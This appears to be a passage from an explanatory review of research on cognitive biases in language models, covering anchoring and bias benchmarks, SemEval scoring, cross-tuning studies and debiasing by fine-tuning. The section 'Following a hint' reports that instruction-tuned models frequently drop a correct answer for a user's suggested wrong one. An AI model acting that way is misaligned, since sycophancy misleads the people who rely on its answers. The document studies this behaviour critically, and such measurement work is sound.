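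The index for the random number should be zero. The index for the reliable source should also be zero if the model has already learned the river's length, but above zero if it has not. Jhang therefore subtracts the random-number index from the reliable-source index to measure how well a model distinguishes between the two anchors. Training that lowered both indices equally would leave a model that ignores good evidence along with bad. *AnchorBench* (2026), a benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. Jhang describes it as separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, with the two kinds reaching the model by different routes in the prompt.

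A model's knowledge of the answer can matter more than how the prompt presents the anchor. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On general-knowledge questions, the model's median anchoring index was 0 because it gave the answer it knew. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Telling it that this was an anchoring test did not help. A researcher who used only one set of questions would conclude that the model was either immune to anchoring or helpless against it, depending on the set. People fall in between, because they anchor substantially even on things they partly know.

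The answer format also changes the result. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index for random anchors fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, but that of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) sets out 2,430 versions of one anchoring test to show how such choices can lead to different conclusions. The versions combine nine models, five questions, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor and two rules for extreme answers. A developer who tries several versions after training and reports the best one can make almost any method look good. Choosing the version before training, or preferably several versions, guards against this.

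### LLM CogBias and its four families

The Malberg benchmark uses one formula for every bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues took a different approach with LLM CogBias, the benchmark introduced in *CogBias*. They sorted biases into four families by the mechanism they thought caused them, and took the questions for each family from an existing dataset.

The judgement family covers estimates and decisions, including anchoring and sunk costs, and uses the Malberg benchmark. The information-processing family covers how information is presented, such as whether a model's preference between two items depends on which comes first. In the social family, the model answers a question about an ambiguous story involving people from different groups, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The response family uses opinion questions to test whether the model favours the option at the top of the list.

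Huang and colleagues ran three models on these questions without any warning about bias:

| Family | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Average shift from control to treatment, on a scale of 0–100 | −4.3 points | −7.7 points | −2.7 points |
| Information processing | Choices that depend on the order of the items | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | Correct answers to ambiguous questions | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
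| Response | Choices of the first option (chance rate: 36.8%) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

The rows have different units and different zero points, so reading down a column doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini has a small judgement problem and a huge response problem. A program that picked at random would average a judgement shift of zero, but it would choose the first option 36.8% of the time and change its preference between two items in about half of the pairs when their order changed. In the social row, a higher number is better. The data don't establish how many points of judgement shift are as bad as one percentage point of order bias. That would depend on the use, since order bias matters more when ranking job applications and judgement shifts matter more when setting budgets.

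Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes are not directly comparable, but still rank the families, with response biases the strongest and social biases the weakest. They suggest that the models share this ranking because of their architecture, but the choice of measures could explain it just as well. Comparisons along a row are safer, and they show that no model is best overall. Qwen, for example, had the smallest judgement shift but the largest order bias.

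Even within a row, the number needs careful interpretation. The judgement shifts are all negative, meaning that the treatment answers were lower on average, but they pool several biases that can shift answers in opposite directions. In Malberg and colleagues' results, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.40 for anchoring and −0.31 for status quo bias, which would nearly cancel in an average. Questions in the judgement family also have no independent right answer. Huang and colleagues count a treatment answer as accurate if it matches the model's own control answer, so a model that always allocates an absurd 100% is scored as fully accurate. This measures consistency, which is reasonable to train for but is not the same as good judgement.

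For the response family, Huang and colleagues also compute "position independence", which is 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of first-option choices. GPT-4o-mini chose the first option 79% of the time, so it scores 0.42. The formula suits questions with two options, but here the chance rate is 36.8%. A model with no position bias would score only 0.74, while a model that picked the first option half the time, well above chance, would score 1. Training to maximise this score would therefore leave some of the bias in place.

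Averaging across families would also hide failures. When Huang and colleagues added debiasing instructions to the prompts, position independence improved by 40.5 percentage points, but accuracy on the judgement questions fell by 4.4 points. The mean of those two changes is a gain of about 18 points, even though the instructions would have made the model worse for a company using it for budgets.

### Combining accuracy and bias in one formula

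Developers usually want a model that is both accurate and unbiased, so a competition with a single ranking has to account for both. SemEval, an annual series of competitions for language software, faced this problem in its 2026 Task 11, which measured the content effect in logical arguments. Systems had to decide whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The arguments fell into four groups, one for each combination of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. For example, "All birds can swim; eagles are birds; therefore eagles can swim" is valid but unbelievable.

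If VB, VU, IB and IU stand for a system's accuracy in the four groups (V for valid, I for invalid, B for believable, U for unbelievable), then:

content effect = (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|) / 4

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The published results show that the content effect is in percentage points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21. With these values, the formula gives about 39.1, which matches the leaderboard.

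A system with an accuracy of 95 and a content effect of 5 scores 95/(1 + ln 6) = 95/2.79, or about 34. A system with an accuracy of 80 and no content effect scores 80/(1 + ln 1) = 80, so it wins although it makes four times as many mistakes. Someone who tossed a coin and happened to be right half the time in every group would also beat the first system, with a score of 50. If the content effect were expressed as a fraction, 0.05 instead of 5, the first system would score about 91 and win. In this example, the choice between points and fractions decides whether the competition rewards accuracy or freedom from bias.

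The penalty rises most steeply when the content effect is near zero. Raising the content effect from 0 to 1 cuts the score by 41%, while raising it from 5 to 6 cuts it by about 5%. For the multilingual part of the task, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 100 for one version of its system and 58.05 for another, which had an accuracy of 99.48 and a content effect of 1.04. A single mistake in 192 questions produces this 42-point difference, because one wrong answer in a group of 48 lowers that group's accuracy by 2.08 points, which opens two of the four gaps and raises the content effect to 1.04.

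Chance alone also produces a content effect, because an unbiased system will rarely make exactly the same number of mistakes in every group. Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large it should be. For a system whose true accuracy is a (as a fraction) in all four groups, with N questions in each, the expected content effect is approximately:

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The English test had 191 questions, or about 48 in each group. With groups this small, an unbiased system with 95% accuracy should show a content effect of about 3.5 by chance, and one with 80% accuracy about 6.5. Their combined scores would be roughly 38 and 27, so with realistic noise the more accurate system ranks higher. A system with 80% accuracy could get a content effect of exactly 0, but only with extraordinary luck. Kartáč and colleagues compared the entries with simulated unbiased systems and found only four with a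 content effect that chance could not easily explain, so much of the leaderboard's ranking was probably due to luck.

The content effect also includes errors that have nothing to do with content. The last two gaps in the formula compare valid with invalid arguments, so a system that tends to answer "invalid" gets a high content effect even if it ignores believability. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tested a method in which a language model translates each argument into symbols and a logic program checks the result. Translation mistakes usually made valid arguments come out as invalid, so the method got about 98% of invalid arguments right but only 52% of valid ones. Believability changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points for either kind of argument. The content effect was still 26.28, almost all of it because the method tended to answer "invalid". A developer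 who saw only that number might train the model to ignore believability, even though believability caused few of the errors.

The answer key can also be wrong. Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 errors their system made on 500 arguments from the training set. Ten came from incorrect labels, nine from differences between Aristotle's logic and modern logic, and only two were clear mistakes by the system. The organisers seem to have fixed the incorrect labels in the test set. A model trained on the original labels would have learned to call some valid arguments invalid.

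These weaknesses matter more once a score becomes a training target. Shaikh and colleagues added a penalty modelled on the content effect to the training of a small text classifier. In the multilingual test, the content effect fell from 8.29 to 1.04 with the penalty and accuracy rose from 91% to 99%, which is a large enough change to take seriously. In the English test with irrelevant premises, the combined score dropped from 46 to 40, but accuracy fell only from 98.95% to 98.42%. That is one more mistake in 190 questions, which is too small a difference to interpret.

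A developer can avoid most of this by reporting accuracy in each of the four groups, with margins of error, and deciding before training how much accuracy to give up to reduce bias. For a medical chatbot, it may be none, because a patient gains little from a model that is wrong equally often about believable and unbelievable claims.

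## Finding the stage of training at which a bias arises

Knowing which stage of training produced a bias helps a developer choose how to remove it. If the cause is the pretraining text, the developer can filter the text and train a new base model, which is extremely expensive, or try to override the bias later. If the cause is the instruction data or the human ratings, replacing those is much cheaper. Several studies since 2023 have compared base models with the chatbots built from them and reached conclusions that appear to contradict each other.

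### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models from three families with their instruction-tuned versions. They tested for belief bias and two decision biases, the decoy effect and the certainty effect. In the decoy effect, adding an option that nobody should want changes the choice between the others. For example, a shopper deciding between a $130 phone and a better $350 phone may switch to the $350 one when the shop adds a third phone that is worse than the $350 one and costs more. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure things. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but also prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. These preferences are inconsistent under expected utility theory, because the second pair of options is the first with both probabilities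 multiplied by four.

A model's bias score was the share of treatment questions on which it chose the option that the bias favours, minus the same share for control questions. For the certainty effect, GPT-3 scored 0.00, its instruction-tuned successor text-davinci-002 scored 0.24, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, scored 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Belief bias also rose in every model family. The decoy effect was less consistent. When the decoy favoured the more expensive product, Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.24, but T5's fell from 0.02 to −0.18.

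A base model can score zero on a bias test because it can't do the task, so a bias that appears only after instruction tuning was not necessarily created by it. For example, a model that calls every argument valid has no measured belief bias, and one that always picks the first option has no measured certainty effect. The researchers had to score the base models differently, by comparing the probabilities of preset answers, because these models tended to reply with more questions. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) gives an example from two-player games, in which the base version of Llama-3-8B mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the actions. Instruction tuning weakened the biases on average, but added one that the base model had not shown.

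### Swapping the instruction data

Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of the base model and the instruction data. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data and recipes. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants. T5's had tuned it on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset, a method they call cross-tuning. If the instruction data cause the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, whichever base model they started from.

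The researchers repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. To reduce computation, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then scored the models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the Malberg benchmark. The other two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. The researchers calculated belief bias as accuracy when the conclusion is believable minus accuracy when the argument uses invented words.

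| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| T5, original full tuning on Flan | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| T5, LoRA on Flan (mean of 3 seeds) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| T5, LoRA on Tulu-2 (mean of 3 seeds) | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| OLMo, base | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| OLMo, original full tuning on Tulu-2 | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| OLMo, LoRA on Tulu-2 (mean of 3 seeds) | 0.00 | −0.20 |
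| OLMo, LoRA on Flan (mean of 3 seeds) | −0.07 | −0.23 |

The belief-bias scores are the clearest evidence of the base model's influence. All six models built on T5 had positive scores and all six built on OLMo had negative ones, whichever dataset the researchers used. Neither base model had much of this bias until it was tuned, but the base model determined the bias's direction. The amount of tuning also mattered, since the original Flan-T5 scored five times as high as the LoRA version.

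Itzhak and colleagues describe OLMo's fall from 0.04 to −0.32 as a decrease in bias, although the score ended up much further from zero. The change may not reflect belief bias. On invalid arguments, full tuning raised OLMo's score from 0.00 to 0.53, so it rejected those with unbelievable conclusions far more often than those about invented things. A model that had simply become more likely to answer "invalid" to any argument about the real world would get both scores. T5's scores after full tuning, 0.50 and 0.39, fit belief bias better, because believable conclusions moved its answers towards "valid" and unbelievable ones moved them towards "invalid".

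### How much the random seed matters

Some biases changed a lot between training runs that differed only in the seed. Across three seeds, OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, and T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. With 1,000 test cases per bias, measurement error can't explain gaps of that size. General knowledge hardly changed, with the three OLMo models answering 45%, 46% and 45% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

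Averaging over seeds only partly reproduced the original models' pattern of biases. Across the biases, the correlation between the average scores and those of the fully tuned originals was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The training shortcuts are probably partly responsible, but each original is also a single run, so its scores may partly reflect its particular seed.

For OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, the standard deviation between seeds averages about 0.10 across the 32 biases. If a developer tests a debiasing method by training three models with it and three without, the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/3), or about 0.08. With so few runs, a typical bias score would have to change by roughly 0.2 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and many papers report only one run with the method and one without.

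### Grouping models by their biases

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues wrote each model's 32 scores as a list, which they call a bias vector. The distance between two vectors is small if the models have similar biases. The researchers grouped the models by base model and then by instruction dataset, and checked which grouping put similar models together. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, it is:

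silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the other models in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when the grouping is unrelated to the biases.

Grouping by base model gave 0.104, and grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, which was no better than chance. A more detailed version, with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios per bias, gave 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, both better than chance. An algorithm that sorted the models without information about their origins reproduced the grouping by base model with two exceptions.

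Models resembled each other more when they shared a base model than when they shared instruction data. But the score of 0.104 is low, and models with different base models were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same one (1.327 against 1.183). Most of the difference between any two models therefore comes from something else, and the seeds are an obvious candidate.

T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size as well as training texts, and the experiment can't show which of these differences shaped the biases attributed to pretraining. A check on six models that other groups had fully tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral partly addresses this, because those two base models are more alike in design. Grouping by base model again did better, scoring 0.096 against 0.014. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so any given grouping has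 a one in ten chance of scoring highest by chance alone.

### Moral advice and the word "no"

Cheung and colleagues found two biases in chatbots' moral advice, an exaggerated preference for inaction (omission bias) and a tendency to answer "no". Both seem to have the opposite source. In the first experiment, four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The second, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate the two biases, and the third, with 491, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

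In the Reddit dilemmas, reversing the question opened a gap of 4.6 percentage points between people's "yes" and "no" answers, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. On questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a hated job that benefits many people, human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

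A fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version had both biases strongly, while the base model did not. Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not either. This shows that further training doesn't produce these biases automatically, so the content of the training must matter.

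The experiment compares only finished models, so it can't show which part of chatbot training is responsible. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, suspects the human ratings of chatbot answers, which may themselves be biased. The evidence also comes from only one model family, and *OMIT the Action* (2026) objects that the measure of omission bias uses only 13 paired stories, which the researchers took from studies of people but did not select in a reproducible way.

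A lean towards "no" may not be a moral judgement. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten recent models 20 dilemmas and varied the question's direction, the order of the options and their labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean a pull away from "yes", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. When the options had neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed no reliable preference for rejecting or approving. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a yes–no score close to zero, but it favoured the approving verdict by 0.42 when every surface feature was balanced.

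Huang did not test base models, so the origin of these tendencies is still unknown. Each would need different training, though. Sonnet 4.5 might only need practice with varied answer formats, but that would not reduce Luna's preference for approval.

### Following a hint

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from five families. They studied seven biases in which a misleading cue can change a model's answer. One is sycophancy, in which the model adopts an answer the user suggested. In others, the cue is an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply in which the model seems to have already committed to an answer.

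The researchers counted a "flip" when a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it. Their counts give the following flip rates, as a share of the cases in which the model either flipped or kept the right answer:

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% | 32% |
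| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54% | 24% |

In four model families, the base models almost never followed the hint. Part of the difference from the tuned models may come from which questions each model could answer. Llama's base model supplied only about 3,200 usable cases, compared with 12,700 for the tuned version. If those were the easier questions, a hint would have been less likely to change its answers.

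One way around this problem is to examine the models' internal activations. For each cue, Gupta and colleagues averaged a model's activations on the prompts where it flipped and subtracted the average for those where it resisted, which gave a direction in activation space. They then measured how far the activations on new prompts lay along that direction. If the direction captures the bias, prompts that cause a flip should score higher than prompts that don't. In the tuned models, a random prompt that caused a flip scored higher than a random one that didn't 69–82% of the time, where chance is 50%.

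Base models flipped too rarely for the same calculation, so the researchers gave them the prompts on which the tuned version had flipped or resisted and looked for a direction that separated the two groups. They repeated the search without the cues as a control, because the questions that cause flips may simply be harder. In the four families with resistant base models, the cue improved the separation by only 1 to 9 percentage points. The improvement was largest for an answer suggested by the user, at 17 points, and averaged 3 points for five other cues. The researchers estimate that tuning strengthens the signal three- to fivefold, but this somewhat overstates the effect of tuning because they subtracted the control only from the base models' results.

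Different cues also had different directions. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier reply both offer the model an answer, but their directions were only loosely related in most families and partly opposed in Llama. Subtracting a cue's direction while the model ran corrected 7–20% of the flips and left at least 90% of the right answers intact, so the directions influence the answer but explain only part of the behaviour. These results apply to models that answer with a single letter, and the directions were much weaker in a pilot with written-out reasoning.

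OLMo-2's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when hint-following arises. Among all the questions that the model got right without a cue, the flip rate was 5.3% in the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. By then the internal directions already resembled those of the final model. In this one model, most of the hint-following arose during fine-tuning on example answers, before preference training began, so human ratings can't be the main cause.

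Qwen doesn't fit the pattern. Its base model flipped more than half the time, and tuning cut the rate by more than half. Qwen's developers had used earlier chatbots to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. This may have passed the flipping on to the base model, although Gupta and colleagues could not test this. If it did, pretraining and post-training are harder to separate as sources of the bias.

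### Can later training remove a bias that pretraining planted?

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Gupta and colleagues and Cheung and colleagues asked whether a bias appears in the tuned model but not in its base model. The cross-tuning experiment tested why tuned models differ from each other. Tuning can bring out a bias whose direction depends on the base model, as it did with belief bias in T5 and OLMo. The studies also cover different kinds of bias. Deferring to a user or to an earlier reply is largely a conversational habit, so a model is more likely to learn it when it is tuned to be an assistant.

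Itzhak and colleagues suggest from their result that developers may do better to act during pretraining, for example by finding and excluding the texts that teach a bias. The experiment leaves open whether post-training can remove a bias that began in pretraining, because neither Flan nor Tulu-2 was designed to remove biases. Flan teaches a model to do language tasks, and Tulu-2 teaches it to hold a conversation. Swapping one for the other shows that ordinary instruction data leave much of a model's bias pattern in place, but it didn't test training data in which every example penalises the bias. The researchers also recommend rewarding unbiased answers as a complement to work on pretraining.

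Their results also suggest that tuning can change biases a great deal. Changing only the random seed reversed OLMo's status quo bias, and post-training more than halved a susceptibility that Qwen's base model had. Fine-tuning aimed at particular biases has since reduced them in other models.

A weaker version of the pessimistic view could still be true. Tuning might suppress a bias on familiar prompts but leave the underlying tendency in the weights, so the bias could reappear on other prompts. Itzhak and colleagues assume such a "latent bias" but infer it from the models' answers instead of measuring it directly. Testing for it would require new kinds of prompts, or internal measurements like those made on the hint-following models, before and after targeted training.

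A bias that arises in post-training isn't necessarily easy to remove. The fine-tuning that made OLMo-2 follow hints also made it a usable assistant, so its developers can't skip that stage. But they could add examples in which the user's suggestion is wrong and the model keeps the right answer, then measure the flip rate again over several seeds.

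## Fine-tuning on rational answers

The most direct way to remove a bias is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects many questions, pairs each with the rational answer, and trains the model to give those answers. This takes thousands of correct answers, so it is practical mainly where a computer can calculate them. Forecasting is a good test case because researchers can generate a series of numbers by a known rule and calculate the best possible forecast.

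### The procedure

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tried to stop Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from extrapolating recent trends. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Find the bias. The researchers give the model forecasting questions, with no advice on how to answer, and compare its forecasts with a rational benchmark. They then set these questions aside as the test set and never train on them.
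2. Build the training pairs. They write new questions in the same format and pair each with the answer a rational forecaster would give. They keep some of these pairs out of training, for validation.
3. Tune the model with LoRA.
4. Stop early. A model that trains on the same pairs for too long learns their quirks. The researchers therefore check its forecasts on the validation questions during training, stop when these no longer improve, and keep the version that did best.
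5. Retest. They give the tuned model the questions from the first step.

The validation questions can't double as the final test, because the researchers picked the version that happened to do well on them.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input x by large tables of weights. To one such table W, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so the output becomes:

h = Wx + BAx

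Training changes only A and B. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. If B has 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,000 columns, together they contain 80,000 weights, or 0.3% as many. B starts out as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W so that the tuned model runs as fast as the original. Training cost Gao and colleagues a few hundred dollars in total.

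### Forecasting artificial series

The first test used first-order autoregressive series, the kind in Bini and colleagues' forecasting task. The persistence, ρ, is the share of each value that carries over to the next. With a long-run mean of 0, a persistence of 0.2 and a latest value of 10, the rational forecast is 2 for the next value and 0.4 for the one after that. A forecaster who extrapolates might forecast 5 for the next value.

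Gao and colleagues adapted a 2023 experiment in which Afrouzi and colleagues had about 207 people forecast such series. Qwen received the last 40 values as a list of numbers and forecast the next two. It then received the next value and forecast again, for 40 rounds. The persistence of the series ranged from 0 to 1, and their noise had a standard deviation of 20.

This design produces two forecasts of each value, one made two steps ahead and one made a step later, when the model has seen one more number. The change between the two is the revision. The error is the actual value minus the later forecast. The researchers then fitted a line to the results:

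error = a + b × revision

If the forecasts are rational, b is zero, because the revision already fully reflects the new value. Suppose instead that a model overreacts. The last value was 0, so it forecast 0 for two steps ahead. The next value is 10, and the model raises that forecast to 5, a revision of +5. The actual value will be 2 on average, so the average error is 2 − 5 = −3. If the new value had been −10, the revision would have been −5 and the average error +3. In both cases the average error has the opposite sign from the revision and is 0.6 times as large, so b is −0.6.

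The table shows b before and after tuning. It also shows the standard deviation of the one-step forecasts and the standard deviation that ideal forecasts would have, which is 20ρ/√(1 − ρ²).

| Persistence | b before | b after | Ideal spread of forecasts | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.059 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
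| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.045 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.027 | no fixed value | 164.3 | 157.1 |

Before tuning, Qwen overreacted at every level of persistence, and most strongly when persistence was low, as people do. The coefficient ran from −0.456 at a persistence of 0 to −0.260 at a persistence of 1. After training on about 30,000 examples, those figures were −0.073 and −0.027, and none of the six coefficients differed significantly from zero. Prompts reduced the bias much less. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor changed almost nothing. A paragraph that explained extrapolation bias and asked the model to avoid it brought the coefficient to −0.438 at a persistence of 0 and −0.150 at a persistence of 1.

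At a persistence of 0, the coefficient isn't statistically significant, but it isn't necessarily zero. The 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.02, and all six estimates are still slightly negative.

Bad two-step forecasts can also make b look better. They add variation to the revisions that is unrelated to the later error, and this pulls b towards zero. With a persistence of 0, the correct forecast is always 0, but the tuned model's two-step forecasts averaged 6.0, up from 3.0 before tuning, and half were above 10. Their standard deviation was 12.1, compared with 4.0 for the one-step forecasts. If the two sets of forecasts were unrelated, b would be about −4.0²/(4.0² + 12.1²), or −0.10, even though every one-step forecast other than 0 is a mistake.

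The spread of the one-step forecasts avoids this problem, and it confirms that they improved a great deal. Before tuning, they varied about as much as the series itself, as they would if the model roughly repeated the latest value. After tuning, their spread was almost exactly right at the higher levels of persistence. The spread of 4.0 at a persistence of 0 is also better than it looks, because the prompt didn't state the persistence, and a statistician who estimated it from 40 numbers would typically miss the ideal forecast by about 3. Tuning therefore nearly removed the bias from one-step forecasts but left the two-step forecasts poor.

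### Forecasting share returns

The second test used the monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Each prompt listed a share's returns over the past twelve months, without the company's name or any dates, so that the model could not recall what happened next. Gao and colleagues trained the model on data from January 2001 to December 2011, validated it on data from 2012 to 2015 and tested it on 51,724 forecasts from 2016 to 2024. Nobody knows the rational forecast for a share, so the training answer was the share's actual return in the following month.

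The researchers measured extrapolation by estimating how strongly the forecasts depended on each past return. Before tuning, the coefficient on last month's return was 0.394, so if a share had done 10 percentage points better last month, the model's forecast for next month was 3.9 points higher. After tuning, the coefficient was −0.120, so the forecast was 1.2 points lower. The rational-investor prompt had raised the coefficient slightly, to 0.430, and the warning about extrapolation had lowered it to 0.234.

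Gao and colleagues treat the tuned model's negative coefficient, −0.120, as a correction, because shares that have just done well tend to do slightly worse the next month. Whether it is an overcorrection depends on the size of that reversal. The paper also reports the same regression on actual returns for the test years, where the coefficient is −0.048. The tuned model therefore has the right sign, but its forecasts imply a reversal 2.5 times as strong as the real one. The estimate for actual returns is uncertain, but its 95% interval, about −0.10 to 0.00, excludes −0.120.

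This looks like an overcorrection, but the model may have accurately learned a pattern in its training data that later changed in the market. Reversals could have been stronger between 2001 and 2011, a period with two market crashes. Running the regression on the training years would distinguish between these explanations.

Another check is whether shares with higher forecasts went on to earn higher returns. Ideally, a forecast one point higher goes with a return one point higher, on average. Before tuning, it went with a return 0.07 points lower, so choosing shares by their forecasts would have done slightly worse than choosing at random. After tuning, it went with a return 0.14 points higher. The model now tended to give higher forecasts to shares that earned more, but the differences between its forecasts were about seven times too large.

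Fine-tuning made the average forecast worse. Shares in the test period returned an average of 1.1% a month. The original model's forecasts had the same average, but the tuned model's averaged 2.9%. Compounded over a year, that is a forecast of 41% against an actual return of 14%. An investor using the tuned model would pick shares slightly better but expect far too much from all of them. Gao and colleagues did not compare the tuned model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who always predicts the long-run average, which would show whether its forecasts are useful overall.

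### Checking for side effects

Gao and colleagues did not test the model's general abilities after tuning. They argue that LoRA preserves the model's understanding of language because it leaves the original weights frozen. Freezing them makes serious damage less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the added weights affect the answer to every prompt, including those unrelated to forecasting. They could have checked for damage with little effort by giving the original and tuned models a general exam such as MMLU, some ordinary requests and a few forecasting questions in a different format.

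Some researchers do check whether debiasing harms reasoning. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained models with exercises that psychologists use to reduce stereotyping in people, then tested them on three reasoning benchmarks and five social bias benchmarks. At best, this reduced average bias to 2%, with reasoning accuracy at 90%. Stereotyping is a different problem from extrapolation, so this result doesn't show that Qwen kept its abilities.

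Gao and colleagues also report one tuned model for each task. Itzhak and colleagues found that some bias scores change a lot when only the random seed changes, so a few repeated runs would make the result more reliable. The improvement on artificial series is probably too large to be due to chance, but the optimism about shares might not appear in every run.

### Training on an ideal reasoner's guesses

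Gao and colleagues used different training answers in their two forecasting tests. For the artificial series, they used the best forecast, which often differs from the actual outcome. For shares, they used the outcome itself. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) compared these two kinds of answer on the same task.

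In the task, a model acts as a travel agent for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then reveals which flight they wanted. The user's tastes never change, so a good agent should improve with each round. There are 624 simulated users, one for every combination of strong, weak or no preference about the four features, except the combination with no preferences at all.

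They also wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that solves the task using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It starts by assuming that the user is equally likely to be any of the 624. If the user picks a direct flight for $750 over one with two stops for $100, the program rules out everyone who would have taken the cheaper flight. It then recommends the flight that best suits the average tastes of those who remain. After five rounds, it picked the user's preferred flight 81% of the time.

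Ordinary models hardly learned from the user's choices. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B all scored 37% or 38% after five rounds, when guessing would give 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51%, and people who played the travel agent scored 47%. Van Steenkiste and Linzen, two of the researchers, explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Asking Gemma to reason step by step did not help, and neither did extending the conversation to 30 rounds.

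The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of the three small models. One version learned from conversations in which the travel agent always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other learned from conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, including its many wrong guesses. Training each version on 6,240 conversations took about an hour. The researchers tested both versions on flights, and also on hotels and real products from an online shop, neither of which appeared in training.

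| Task and model | Original | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights, Llama | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights, Qwen | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
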